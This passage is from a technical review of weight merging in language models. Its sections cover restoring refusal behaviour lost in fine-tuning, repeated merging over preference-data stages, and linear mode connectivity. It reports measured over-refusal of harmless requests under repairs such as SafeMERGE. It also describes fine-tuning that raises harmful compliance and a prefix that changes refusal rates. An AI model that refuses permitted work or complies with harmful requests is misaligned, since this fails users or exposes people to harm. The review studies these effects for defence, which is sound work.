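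$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre-trained}} + (1-\alpha)\Big(\tfrac12\theta_{\text{instruction}}+\tfrac12\theta_{\text{reasoning}}\Big)$$

After 1,600 steps of RLHF, the version with α = 0.1 averaged 55.2 across nine tests, compared with 51.5 for the unmerged reasoning model. The pre-trained model was not the only addition, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Zheng and colleagues were concerned with lost pre-trained knowledge and the collapse in answer length, and they did not test whether the model kept earlier preferences.

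The experiments with other values of α come closer to the developer's problem, because the pre-trained model predates everything the two fine-tuned models had learned about answering users. As the pre-trained model's share of the merge rose from 10% to 90%, the score on MMLU fell only from 82.7 to 81.3. On ArenaHard, where another language model judges answers to difficult user requests, the score fell from 35.9 to 11.5. All these models went through the same RLHF after the merge, but it did not make up for the behaviour that the merge had diluted. Pulling the direct policy back towards a checkpoint from before the cautious one could weaken its caution in the same way.

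## Can merging restore safety behaviour lost in later fine-tuning?

Chat models learn early to refuse harmful requests, partly from preference data. They can lose some of this behaviour when later fine-tuned on harmless material such as mathematics problems or medical questions. The new data rarely contain harmful requests, so refusal is a norm that is no longer labelled. Several groups have merged such models with safer ones and counted the harmful answers before and after. These experiments are among the closest measured cases of a model losing an earlier norm and regaining it, although the later training was supervised fine-tuning on a task, not a second round of preference training.

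### Averaging with the predecessor, or adding a safety vector

The simplest repair averages the fine-tuned model with its aligned predecessor, the model from which fine-tuning began, and gives the fine-tuned model a share of λ. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a different repair called RESTA. It adds a safety vector s, scaled by a coefficient γ, to the fine-tuned model:

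$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,s, \qquad s = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}$$

For the unaligned model, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a version of the same model that lacked the safety behaviour but was still helpful. The pre-trained model would have been a poor choice, because its difference from the chat model includes helpfulness as well as safety.

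They assume that fine-tuning changes the weights by a useful task shift t and an unwanted step against safety of size c, so that θ_tuned = θ_aligned + t − cs. The two repairs then give

$$\text{averaging:}\quad \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda t - \lambda c\,s$$

$$\text{adding the safety vector:}\quad \theta_{\text{aligned}} + t - (c-\gamma)\,s$$

At λ = ½, averaging undoes half the damage but also discards half of what the model learned about the task. Adding the safety vector with γ = c undoes all the damage and leaves the task shift unchanged. If γ is larger than c, the model ends up further along the safety vector than its predecessor and may refuse more.

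This advantage depends on safety and the task occupying separate directions in the weights, and researchers disagree about whether they do. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for comparing safety repairs, cites work finding that safety is concentrated in a small part of weight space, but also work finding that linear methods cannot separate safety updates from capability updates. If the two overlap, adding the safety vector also disturbs the model's performance on the task.

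### What RESTA recovered

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on mathematics. They then added the safety vector with γ = 0.5 and had GPT-4 judge the answers to harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the five fine-tuned models:

| Test and type of fine-tuning | Original model | Fine-tuned | With safety vector |
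|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA, LoRA adapters | 2.2 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
| CatQA, all weights | 2.2 | 22.2 | 4.7 |
| HarmfulQA, LoRA adapters | 1.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| HarmfulQA, all weights | 1.5 | 10.6 | 1.5 |

HarmfulQA is the cleaner test because the safety vector was built using some CatQA questions. The vector also worked across languages, though less completely. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, it cut the LoRA models' rate of harmful answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

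The repair lowered scores on the five task tests by at most 1.3 points. Bhardwaj and colleagues also varied γ for the model tuned on Chinese instructions. Task performance stayed close to its original level up to γ = 1, by which point safety had reached that of the original Llama-2. The usual γ of 0.5 may therefore not have restored all the lost safety.

### Comparing the repairs on the same models

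Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers in which fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. They first train a separate LoRA adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers. For each layer, they take the difference V between the aligned and unaligned weights, and use it to project the fine-tuned adapter's update ΔW:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos(\Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W)$$

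A low ρ means the update points away from the directions associated with safety. If a layer's ρ is below a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.8, the method averages that layer with the same layer of the safe adapter. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

They compared this with RESTA and with a method by Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), from *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, which merges the fine-tuned model with its aligned predecessor. They also tried mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The tests covered two Llama and two Qwen models, each fine-tuned on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Averaging the published figures over the eight combinations gives:

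| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned predecessor | 12.2 | 60.7 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 23.2 | 70.3 |
| RESTA | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Merged with the predecessor | 14.1 | 67.0 |
| Safety examples in the training data | 12.0 | 70.3 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9 | 71.0 |

Answers were counted as harmful if Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, flagged them on the DirectHarm test. Merging with the older model recovered 82% of the lost safety and kept 65% of the gain in task accuracy. If both measures had changed in a straight line between the two models, these percentages would add up to 100, but they add up to 147. This resembles the quadratic case for two rewards, in which the first part of a move back towards the older model recovers much of what was lost and gives up little of what was gained.

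RESTA kept only 17% of the gain in accuracy, far less than in its own paper. On the Qwen-2.5 model tuned for mathematics, it lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with a LoRA adapter trained on GSM8K, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy from RESTA, while Djuhera and colleagues measured a loss of 2.4 points. Seth and colleagues point out that researchers typically test each repair on their own damaged models, with their own implementation and judge, which makes such disagreements hard to resolve.

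SafeMERGE produced fewer harmful answers than the predecessor, so it must have added safety as well as restoring it. This is unsurprising because the safe adapter brings in new safety training. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, a form of replay, reduced harmful answers to the predecessor's level without merging and with no average loss of task accuracy. A developer who still has suitable examples and controls the fine-tuning therefore gains less from merging than the comparison with the unrepaired model suggests.

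The choice of layers mattered a great deal. A layer's weights can move a long way to learn a task without the layer losing safety. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far the weights had moved instead of in which direction, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.2% to 42.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful answers fell only to 17.4%, compared with 8.8% for the normal method.

Other methods also try to preserve task performance. *EnchTable* (2025) splits the safety and task vectors into components and scales the safety vector according to how much the two vectors interfere. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between a specialist model's task vector and an alignment vector, and report that the resulting specialists are safer and remain useful (*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*).

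### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so a repair can lower the rate of harmful answers and still be bad. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave five fine-tuned models 1,000 harmless instructions each before and after several repairs. One of the repairs, SafeMERGE, raised the share of refusals by 11.2 to 19.1 percentage points, averaging 15. Accuracy on school mathematics would barely reflect this increase, because few of the questions look dangerous. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) also found that standard merging methods did not resolve the conflict between improving safety and avoiding excessive refusal.

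Chhabra and colleagues propose a narrower repair, SPECTRA. It takes a single direction r from the aligned predecessor: the average internal activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. It then changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^\top \tilde W$$

where W̃ is the part of W that responds most strongly to harmful prompts and α sets the strength. The added term pushes the model towards refusal when a prompt activates that part, and does little otherwise. SPECTRA transfers one feature of the older model instead of averaging all its weights.

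Chhabra and colleagues tested it on harmful requests from each model's own field:

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful compliance before (%) | After SPECTRA (%) | Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0 | 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5 | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8 | 7.0 | +1.3 |

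Medical test scores did not change, and scores on the law and finance tests changed by −2.2 to +3.3 points. The largest loss on a general test was five points, for the Gemma finance model, which also had the largest improvement in safety. These results required separate settings for each model, so a developer would need examples of both harmful and harmless requests to choose those settings.

### Whether fine-tuning erases refusal

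Refusal may be easy to restore because fine-tuning suppresses it without erasing the information it depends on. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), after a short run of harmless fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0%, and 50 examples were enough after a much longer run. Adding a fixed prefix, without changing the weights, lowered compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B. The prefix contains no information about what is harmful, so that information must still have been in the model.

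*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B model. By the third step of its restoration method, the model's losses on individual harmful examples correlated at 0.996 with the original model's. The correlation on ordinary instructions was only 0.46, so the method restored the safety behaviour without fully restoring the old model.

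If later training has only suppressed a preference, a small change in the weights may be enough to restore it. Briefly retraining on a few dozen old examples might also restore it, so merging is most useful when the developer has the old checkpoint but not the old data. Both methods may work less well if the features underlying the preference have eroded.

### When one of the merged models is poorly aligned

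Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can also make the result unsafe. They proposed using safety data to choose each model's share of the merge, so that the choice depends on safe behaviour as well as skill.

This is compatible with the successful repairs. In the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, merging reduced harmful answers from the fine-tuned model's 23.2% to 14.1%, still above the predecessor's 12.2%. Whether merging counts as restoring or damaging alignment therefore depends on which of the two models the developer would otherwise have released.

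Merging with an older model can restore a safety behaviour only if the older model has that behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their unaligned base models. The merged models scored as less safe on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, as the base model's share grew.

A later experiment shows that a merged model can keep a norm that one of its source models lacks. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse harmful prompts and another to grade how harmful medical prompts are. The first refused 88.0% of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the second refused only 0.8%. A model made by averaging their weights equally still refused 81.1%, far above the 44.4% midpoint between the two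 refusal rates.

The refusal model's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's in each layer, so it dominated the average. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both models on the same number of examples, the refusal model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks and the equal-weight average refused 58.8%. A poorly aligned model may therefore do more damage when its update is large. The experiment did not test Hammoud and colleagues' remedy, since every merge gave the two models equal weight.

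### From refusal to finer norms

The same experiment suggests that results for refusal may not generalise to other preferences. Before merging, the grading model sorted medical prompts into four levels of harm with 77.0% accuracy. After merging, accuracy fell to 12.7% with linear averaging, 12.9% with spherical interpolation and below 1% with two methods that drop some weight changes and resolve sign conflicts. Random guessing would score 25%. Refusal survived all four merges, at 81% to 85%.

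The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so the models had not learned opposite changes. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the greater length of the refusal vector. But when they trained the refusal model on less data, and its largest weight changes became much rarer, accuracy under the linear average was even lower, at 10.5%. Only one of the four methods was then more accurate than the linear average, at 20.0%, and its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

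Another possible cause is that an equal merge halves the grading vector. The merged models scored below random guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a usable grade. Such a failure would count as an error even if the model still recognised the harm. A preference about tone or emphasis does not depend on a fixed output format, so it might survive merging better than these grades did. The experiment used one small model and one pair of skills.

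Most norms in preference data are more diffuse than refusal. A judge can usually tell whether a model has refused, and a single direction in the model's activations can account for much of the behaviour. Caution about medical questions, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A good answer about chest pain urges the reader to seek help quickly, while one about a cold may need no warning.

The developer in the running case could still copy RESTA's approach. The cautious task vector would take the place of the safety vector:

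$$\theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{direct}} + \gamma\,\tau_{\text{cautious}}$$

This method needs only saved checkpoints and, unlike averaging, does not shrink the direct update. However, it would strengthen caution everywhere the cautious annotators had taught it, including in answers about colds, where the later annotators deliberately overruled them. The resulting unneeded disclaimers would be the counterpart of refusals of harmless requests in the safety experiments. To choose γ, the developer would need held-out pairs about colds as well as chest pain, because a score for caution alone would keep rising as the answers became too cautious.

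## How should models be merged when preference data arrive in stages?

The repairs described so far merge an older and a newer model once. But preference data usually keep arriving, and the developer in the running case may have five datasets within a few years. For each new dataset, the developer has to choose which weights to start training from and which models to merge afterwards.

### How quickly the first stage fades

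Let θ(t) be the model trained in stage t and m(t) the merge that the developer releases after it. A simple rule gives every new model the same share α:

$$m(t) = (1-\alpha)\,m(t-1) + \alpha\,\theta(t), \qquad m(1) = \theta(1)$$

This running merge is an exponential moving average, like WARP's anchor, except that it moves once per dataset instead of once per training step.

Suppose every stage starts from the same SFT model θ₀ and produces a task vector τₜ. After T stages, the release is

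$$m(T) = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)^{T-1}\tau_1 + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{T-t}\,\tau_t$$

If the cautious dataset came first and α = 0.5, its share is 50% after two stages but 6.25% after five. An equal average of the five models would give it 20%. The developer can compute that average without storing the old models by setting α = 1/t at stage t. But the newest dataset then also gets a 20% share, and each further dataset has less effect than the one before.

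The outcome is different if each stage starts from the last merge, so that θ(t) = m(t−1) + uₜ, where uₜ is the update learned in stage t. Then

$$m(T) = \theta_0 + \tau_1 + \alpha\,(u_2 + u_3 + \dots + u_T)$$

The cautious task vector stays at full strength however many stages follow, and each later update stays at strength α, much as in WARP's successive rounds. Earlier updates now lose their effect only where later ones interfere with them.

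The developer could also train each stage from the last fine-tuned model, before merging, and release the running merge. Every later model then contains the earlier updates, so an update's strength in the release is the combined share of all models from its stage onwards. With α = 0.5, the strengths after five stages are:

| Update from stage | Start from SFT model, equal average | Start from SFT model, running merge | Start from last merge | Start from last fine-tuned model |
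|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These figures describe weights, and a full-strength update does not guarantee that the behaviour survives. Suppose each later training run erases a fixed fraction of whatever caution its starting model has, and that caution changes in proportion to the weights. This much of the original caution would remain after four more stages:

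| Schedule | Each run erases 10% | Each run erases half | Strength of newest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, no merging | 66% | 6% | 100% |
| Start from last merge | 81% | 32% | 50% |
| Start from last fine-tuned model, release running merge | 73% | 19% | 50% |
| Start from SFT model, running merge | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| Start from SFT model, equal average | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Starting each run from the last merge protects the first norm best unless each run erases more than about two-thirds of it. If runs erase more than that, training each model separately from the SFT model and averaging them equally would keep more. In experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, one further stage removed about two-thirds of the earlier preference's lead over the neutral baseline in one training order and a third in the other. Either situation is therefore plausible, so the developer has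 to measure how much each run erases.

### Which choices mattered in experiments

Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, compared such schedules in a framework they call TIME. They adapted CLIP to 41 image datasets spread over 20 stages. At each stage, they varied three things:

- the starting point: the original CLIP, the latest fine-tuned model or the running merge
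- the model to release: the latest fine-tuned model, the running merge or a merge of all the models so far
- the merging technique, such as plain averaging, spherical interpolation or task arithmetic.

They measured average accuracy on the 41 training datasets, and accuracy on 22 others they never trained on. They call the second measure retention, but it tracks the general ability CLIP had from the start. The first measure averages old and new tasks together, so gains on recent tasks can hide a loss on the earliest.

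Training every model from the original CLIP and merging them all gave an overall score of at most 54.6%, with little difference between the seven merging techniques tested. These merges did poorly at adding new knowledge, perhaps partly because an equal average of 20 models leaves each task vector at 5% strength. Adding stored data from earlier tasks to the training raised the score to 58.2%. Also giving recent models larger shares of the merge raised it to 58.9%, still slightly below ordinary replay at 59.1%.

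Udandarao and colleagues then tested eight combinations of starting point and released model, using plain averaging. They got the best balance between new and old knowledge by using the running merge as both the starting point and the released model. When they replaced plain averaging with more elaborate techniques, accuracy on the training datasets changed by less than the normal variation between repeated runs.

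The best share for the new model in the merge was smaller when each stage trained for longer. In sequences of 50 and 100 stages, other schedules kept up at first, but their performance dropped sharply near the end. A developer who tests a schedule on only two or three preference datasets may therefore miss later failures.

Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, came to a slightly different conclusion about the starting point. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on sequences of language tasks, such as sorting news articles and answering questions, and kept a single running merge of its LoRA adapters. After the final task, the average scores over all tasks were:

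| Starting point for each stage | Text classification | 15 mixed tasks | SuperNI (more varied tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter | 65.7 | 59.6 | 31.1 |
| Last merge | 80.3 | 74.2 | 34.0 |
| Last fine-tuned adapter | 80.4 | 74.8 | 37.2 |

Starting afresh was clearly worst, as Udandarao and colleagues also found. The last fine-tuned adapter was a better start than the last merge, but the difference was tiny on two of the benchmarks. On SuperNI, most of the difference came from one of the two task orders, in which the adapter scored 35.7 and the merge 30.5. Choosing between these two therefore seems less important than avoiding a fresh start.

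At stage i, Qiao and Mahdavi give the new adapter a share of 1/√i, which is 71% at the second stage and 45% at the fifth. If the updates are perpendicular, this keeps the size of the changes to the merge steady. This schedule scored higher on average than constant shares of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. After five stages, the first adapter makes up only 3.4% of the merge, but each later adapter started from the previous one and still contains whatever earlier learning its training has not erased.

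They also average only the B matrices of the LoRA adapters and take A from the newest adapter, which avoids the cross terms that arise from averaging both matrices. Adapters trained on different tasks had much more similar A matrices than B matrices, so the older B matrices should still roughly fit the new A. Averaging only B scored 33.8 on SuperNI, compared with 33.3 for averaging both. The full method, which also makes the rows of A perpendicular before each stage, scored 37.2.

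### Selecting weights instead of averaging them

Averaging weakens a change that only one stage made. MagMax avoids this by keeping only the change with the largest absolute size for each weight. To find these changes, the developer fine-tunes one model through all the stages and computes each checkpoint's task vector relative to the original model.

Suppose the cautious stage raised a weight by 0.3, and the direct stage then lowered it to 0.1 above its original value. MagMax would restore the 0.3 increase. But if the direct stage had lowered the weight to 0.4 below its original value, MagMax would keep the 0.4 decrease. For a single weight, MagMax can undo a partial reversal but not a larger change in the opposite direction. Experiments are needed to test whether the same is true of a norm that depends on millions of weights.

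MagMax also tends to favour the last stage. *Tunable MAGMAX* (Hiroshima, Uchida and Shirakawa, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which that stage supplied more than 40% of the merged weights. Its version of the method gives each stage a quota of weights. If each stage's quota is twice that of the next, the first of five stages supplies 52% of the weights and the last 3%. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, divided into 5, 20 or 50 stages, quotas that favoured earlier stages gave higher accuracy on the first task than MagMax did. Quotas that favoured later stages matched or exceeded MagMax's accuracy on the last task.

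Hiroshima and colleagues' "preference vector" is the list of quotas, which sets priorities among image-classification tasks rather than recording human judgements of answers. They can also set the quotas automatically by comparing a small sample from the intended use with each stage's training data. In a 20-stage test on CIFAR-100, matching the mix of labels raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%. It brought no gain in a five-stage test on ImageNet-R, a collection of unusual renderings of objects.

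These results may not transfer to language models trained on very different tasks. In Qiao and Mahdavi's tests, MagMax scored 80.3 on text classification, almost matching their own method's 80.4. On SuperNI, it scored 11.2, while plain sequential fine-tuning scored 22.6. They attribute this to the lower similarity between SuperNI's tasks, because taking the largest change from one task can discard changes that another needs.

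### Merging without the old models

Many merging methods require every earlier model. In *Revitalizing the Beginning*, Wang and Deng (2026) tested three existing methods on ImageNet-R, divided into ten stages, to see what happens when a developer may keep only the original model, the last merge and the model just trained. Accuracy was between 82.9% and 83.3% with all past models available, and between 77.1% and 80.1% under this limit.

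Missing models probably don't fully explain the drop under the strict limit. MagMax fell from 83.3% to 80.1%, even though it can be computed step by step from only the latest model and the merge so far. The strict limit also required each stage to train from the merged model. Wang and Deng found signs that merged models adapt slowly, since the gradient barely changed direction along the path of the next training run. Slow adaptation may be a disadvantage of starting from the last merge, the schedule that worked best in TIME.

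Their own method, Trajectory Regularized Merging, treats the merge as a short optimisation. It searches among combinations of the old merge's task vector, the new model's task vector and one random direction perpendicular to the difference between them. The search aims for three things:

- low loss on the current task
- internal activations close to the average of the old merge's and the new model's
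- a large gradient, so that the next stage can learn quickly.

The method reached 83.2%, close to the results with all past models stored. Without the random direction it reached 79.8%, a surprisingly large drop from removing one direction in a model with tens of millions of weights.

The search uses only data from the current stage, which in the running case would be the direct annotators' prompts. If none of these prompts concerned chest pain, the search would never check the merged model's answers about it, and the old activations would constrain those answers only indirectly.

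Saving storage is a weaker reason to use such a method for preference training. The running merge needs only its previous version and the new model, but a developer who also saves the cautious checkpoint can return to it if tests on held-out cautious pairs show that retention has fallen.

### Interpolating between years

In most of these experiments, each stage introduced a new task or new classes of object. But when preferences change, the questions may stay the same while the preferred answers drift. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) studied a similar drift in ordinary text in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned T5 on data from one year or one month at a time and called the resulting task vectors time vectors.

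Performance fell roughly linearly as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. The time vectors showed the same drift, with vectors from closer periods pointing in more similar directions. In news text, a model trained on one month also did relatively well on the same month in other years.

They then interpolated between models from the first and last years of a dataset and tested them only on the years between. The news datasets ran from 2012 to 2016, and the dataset for predicting political affiliation from 2015 to 2020. For the largest T5 model, the averages were:

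| Model | News text, perplexity (lower is better) | News summaries, ROUGE-L | Political affiliation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.92 | 38.6 | 0.689 |
| Last year | 13.84 | 35.1 | 0.697 |
| Equal merge | 13.77 | 38.9 | 0.777 |
| Best λ for each test year | 13.75 | 40.1 | 0.794 |
| Trained on the test year itself | 13.65 | 42.4 | 0.834 |

ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, and F1 combines two kinds of classification error into one score. The equal merge beat both original models on all three tasks, although the gain on summaries was small. The best shares followed the order of the years, so the best share for the 2012 model was larger for 2013 than for 2015.

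By analogy, if medical annotators had moved steadily from caution to directness, an equal merge might fit the standards of a year halfway through the shift. That would help a developer who wanted a compromise or had lost the data from the middle years, but it would not show that the merge had retained the original standard. A merge that fits 2014 well presumably fits 2012 less well, and the averages in the table leave out the first and last years, where such a loss would appear.

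Nylund and colleagues also tried to update a model for a later year without new labels. They took a summariser trained on 2012 data, added a multiple of the time vector for plain news text from a later year, and subtracted a multiple of the one for 2012. The updates generally helped more as the gap in years grew, and worked better with larger models. But rescaling the summariser's own task vector sometimes helped too, so the newer text may not explain the whole improvement. If the approach worked for preferences, a developer could update an assistant's knowledge of the world without new annotation, but plain text from a later year has no labels showing which answers annotators now prefer.

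### Merging past policies into the reference

*TPMM-DPO* is one of the few methods that merge policies from successive rounds of preference training. In ordinary iterative DPO, the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next. If a round learns from wrong labels, its errors then affect the reference as well as the starting policy. *TPMM-DPO* replaces the reference with a merge of all the policies so far:

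$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1$$

The method keeps the past policies frozen while it learns their shares. It adjusts the shares to make the merged policy more likely to produce the preferred answers than the rejected ones, with a bonus for spreading the shares across several policies. Without this bonus, the shares tended to concentrate on a single checkpoint, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. When the bonus was too strong, the shares became almost equal, and the win rate fell to 64.8%.

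The experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and the helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. After each round, the current policy wrote new answers to the training prompts, and a fixed reward model, UltraRM-13B, ranked them to make the next set of pairs. Unless stated otherwise, the experiment then reversed a random 10% of the labels. GPT-4.1-nano compared the policies' answers with those of the SFT model:

| Method | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, unfamiliar prompts |
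|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Merged reference, equal shares | 56.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
| Merged reference, learned shares | 56.8 | 62.9 | 68.4 | 58.7 |

The first round is the same for all three because the SFT model is the only possible reference at that point. Equal shares prevented the decline in the third round and recovered most of the loss on unfamiliar prompts. Learned shares added another 4.7 points on familiar prompts, but only 1.5 on unfamiliar ones. A version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels but does no merging reached 65.9%, better than the plain average.

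*TPMM-DPO* outperformed iterative DPO even when no labels were reversed, with third-round win rates of 70.8% and 63.9%. With 30% of labels reversed, the rates were 58.9% and 53.2%. With 50% reversed, the labels carried no information and the two methods were almost level, at 50.1% and 49.0%.

At 70%, most labels opposed the reward model's ranking. The win rate fell to 46.4% for *TPMM-DPO* and 42.8% for iterative DPO, so the merged reference seems to have slowed the move in the wrong direction. There was no earlier norm to retain, because the same share of labels was wrong in every round, including the first.

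The reward model was fixed, so every round trained the policy towards the same noisy standard. The results show that merging can stabilise this repeated training, but not whether a later policy still agrees with annotators whose standard has since changed. The evaluation also used the judge's choices between complete answers rather than agreement with held-out pairs from an earlier round.

The method's final model is the policy from the last round, not the merge. If a developer used it for the cautious and direct datasets, only the reference in the DPO loss would protect caution. The developer would also need some cautious pairs to set the shares, as when choosing λ, because direct pairs alone would favour the direct policy.

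### What developers of released models report

Technical reports show that developers merge models in practice, but mostly for purposes other than retaining earlier preferences. Several of the merges they describe take place before preference training begins. For *Limite 1B*, a small model documented in November 2026, the developers trained three copies of one pre-trained checkpoint on high-quality text and averaged them equally. The average beat each copy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and the developers released it alongside the checkpoint from which post-training began.

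*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) offers weaker support for merging. The team averaged checkpoints from the end of pre-training, either equally or with more weight on later ones. This brought small gains in German, but the team kept the unmerged checkpoint as its main choice.

Google used merging during preference training, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The company post-trained its Gemma 3 models with improved versions of WARM and WARP, and averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The use of these methods in a released model is good evidence that averaging works at that scale, but not that it preserves older preferences when newer ones arrive.

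*EngGPT2* (2026) describes merging the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of an Italian–English model with checkpoints from its preference training. The developers trained the SFT model for one epoch with a variant of DPO, saved 16 checkpoints, and combined the SFT model with two to six of them. They tried giving the checkpoints small equal shares, large equal shares, shares that grew over time and shares that shrank.

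The merges scored about the same. The developers chose a recipe that gave the SFT model most of the weight and the later checkpoints small equal shares, because it had a slight but consistent advantage. In the running case, the same recipe would dilute caution, as any strong pull towards the SFT model does. The answers in EngGPT2's preference pairs came from two Qwen3 models, one large and one very small, so that stage probably taught the model more about general answer quality than about a norm that annotators might later revise.

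Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes the most elaborate schedule. The company trained an initial instruction-following model with 111 billion parameters, then trained six specialists from it for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long texts and answers based on retrieved documents. It merged the six, trained six new specialists from the merged model using preference pairs or checkable rewards, and merged those too. Because the new specialists all started from the first merge, what the model learned in the first stage did not need a separate share of the weight in the second merge.

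Cohere merged the specialists by plain averaging and chose each one's share by hand. Spherical interpolation and task vectors brought no significant improvement, in line with the results from TIME. Giving a specialist a larger share usually improved performance in its own field, but the damage to other fields was much harder to predict. Cohere also tried leaving each specialist out of the merge in turn to find those that harmed the rest. Small differences in style or formatting sometimes caused such conflicts. Cohere reduced these conflicts by adding some data from other fields to each specialist's training, and concluded that consistency between the specialists mattered more than maximizing each one's performance.

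The same problem could arise when a developer merges preferences from different periods. Two annotation teams may agree on how to answer questions about chest pain but use different templates for their example answers, and the difference in format could harm the merge. Detecting this kind of damage also takes more effort than merging. Cohere used about 500 metrics to guide the final model, and found that evaluating the merges, rather than making them, limited how many it could try.

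After the second merge, Cohere trained the model again on its highest-scoring answers, on preference pairs and with RLHF, rather than relying on merging to settle the model's general preferences. This polishing was meant to repair faults introduced by merging and to improve tone and style, which affect answers in every field. If the developer in the running case adds a similar step, it will also affect whatever caution the merge retained. A retention score measured just after merging would then be out of date by release, so the developer should test the cautious pairs again on the polished model.

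## Where does the straight line between two models break down?

All these schedules rely on a merged model performing roughly in between the models that went into it, a condition called linear mode connectivity. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights usually satisfy it, but some language models clearly don't.

### Same start, same data, different rules

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a 2018 pre-trained language model. Each classifier was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Classifiers for the same task had the same training data and differed only in the random seed.

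The 100 MNLI classifiers fell into two clusters. Models within a cluster were well connected, but lines between the clusters crossed a barrier. The two clusters had nearly the same average accuracy on ordinary test questions, 84.4% and 83.9%.

The two clusters differed more on HANS, a diagnostic test made up of sentence pairs that mislead a model relying on shortcuts. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", although the main words are the same. On pairs of this kind, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. The smaller cluster mostly ignored word order. The larger one used syntax but relied on a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any clause it contains. Such a model would wrongly label "The dog barked" as implied by "If the dog barked, the cat ran".

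QQP also produced two clusters, but the evidence about rules is weaker there. On questions with rearranged words, the clusters' F1 scores were 0.436 and 0.424, and ordinary test scores predicted the barriers better than this diagnostic. On CoLA, barriers separated only one of 48 models from the rest, and that model did best on unfamiliar kinds of sentences.

Differences in the order of hidden units did not explain the barriers, since the alignment method from *Git Re-Basin* left the units where they were. Longer training did not remove the barriers either. On QQP, some models near the edge of the smaller cluster moved towards the larger one, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly separated.

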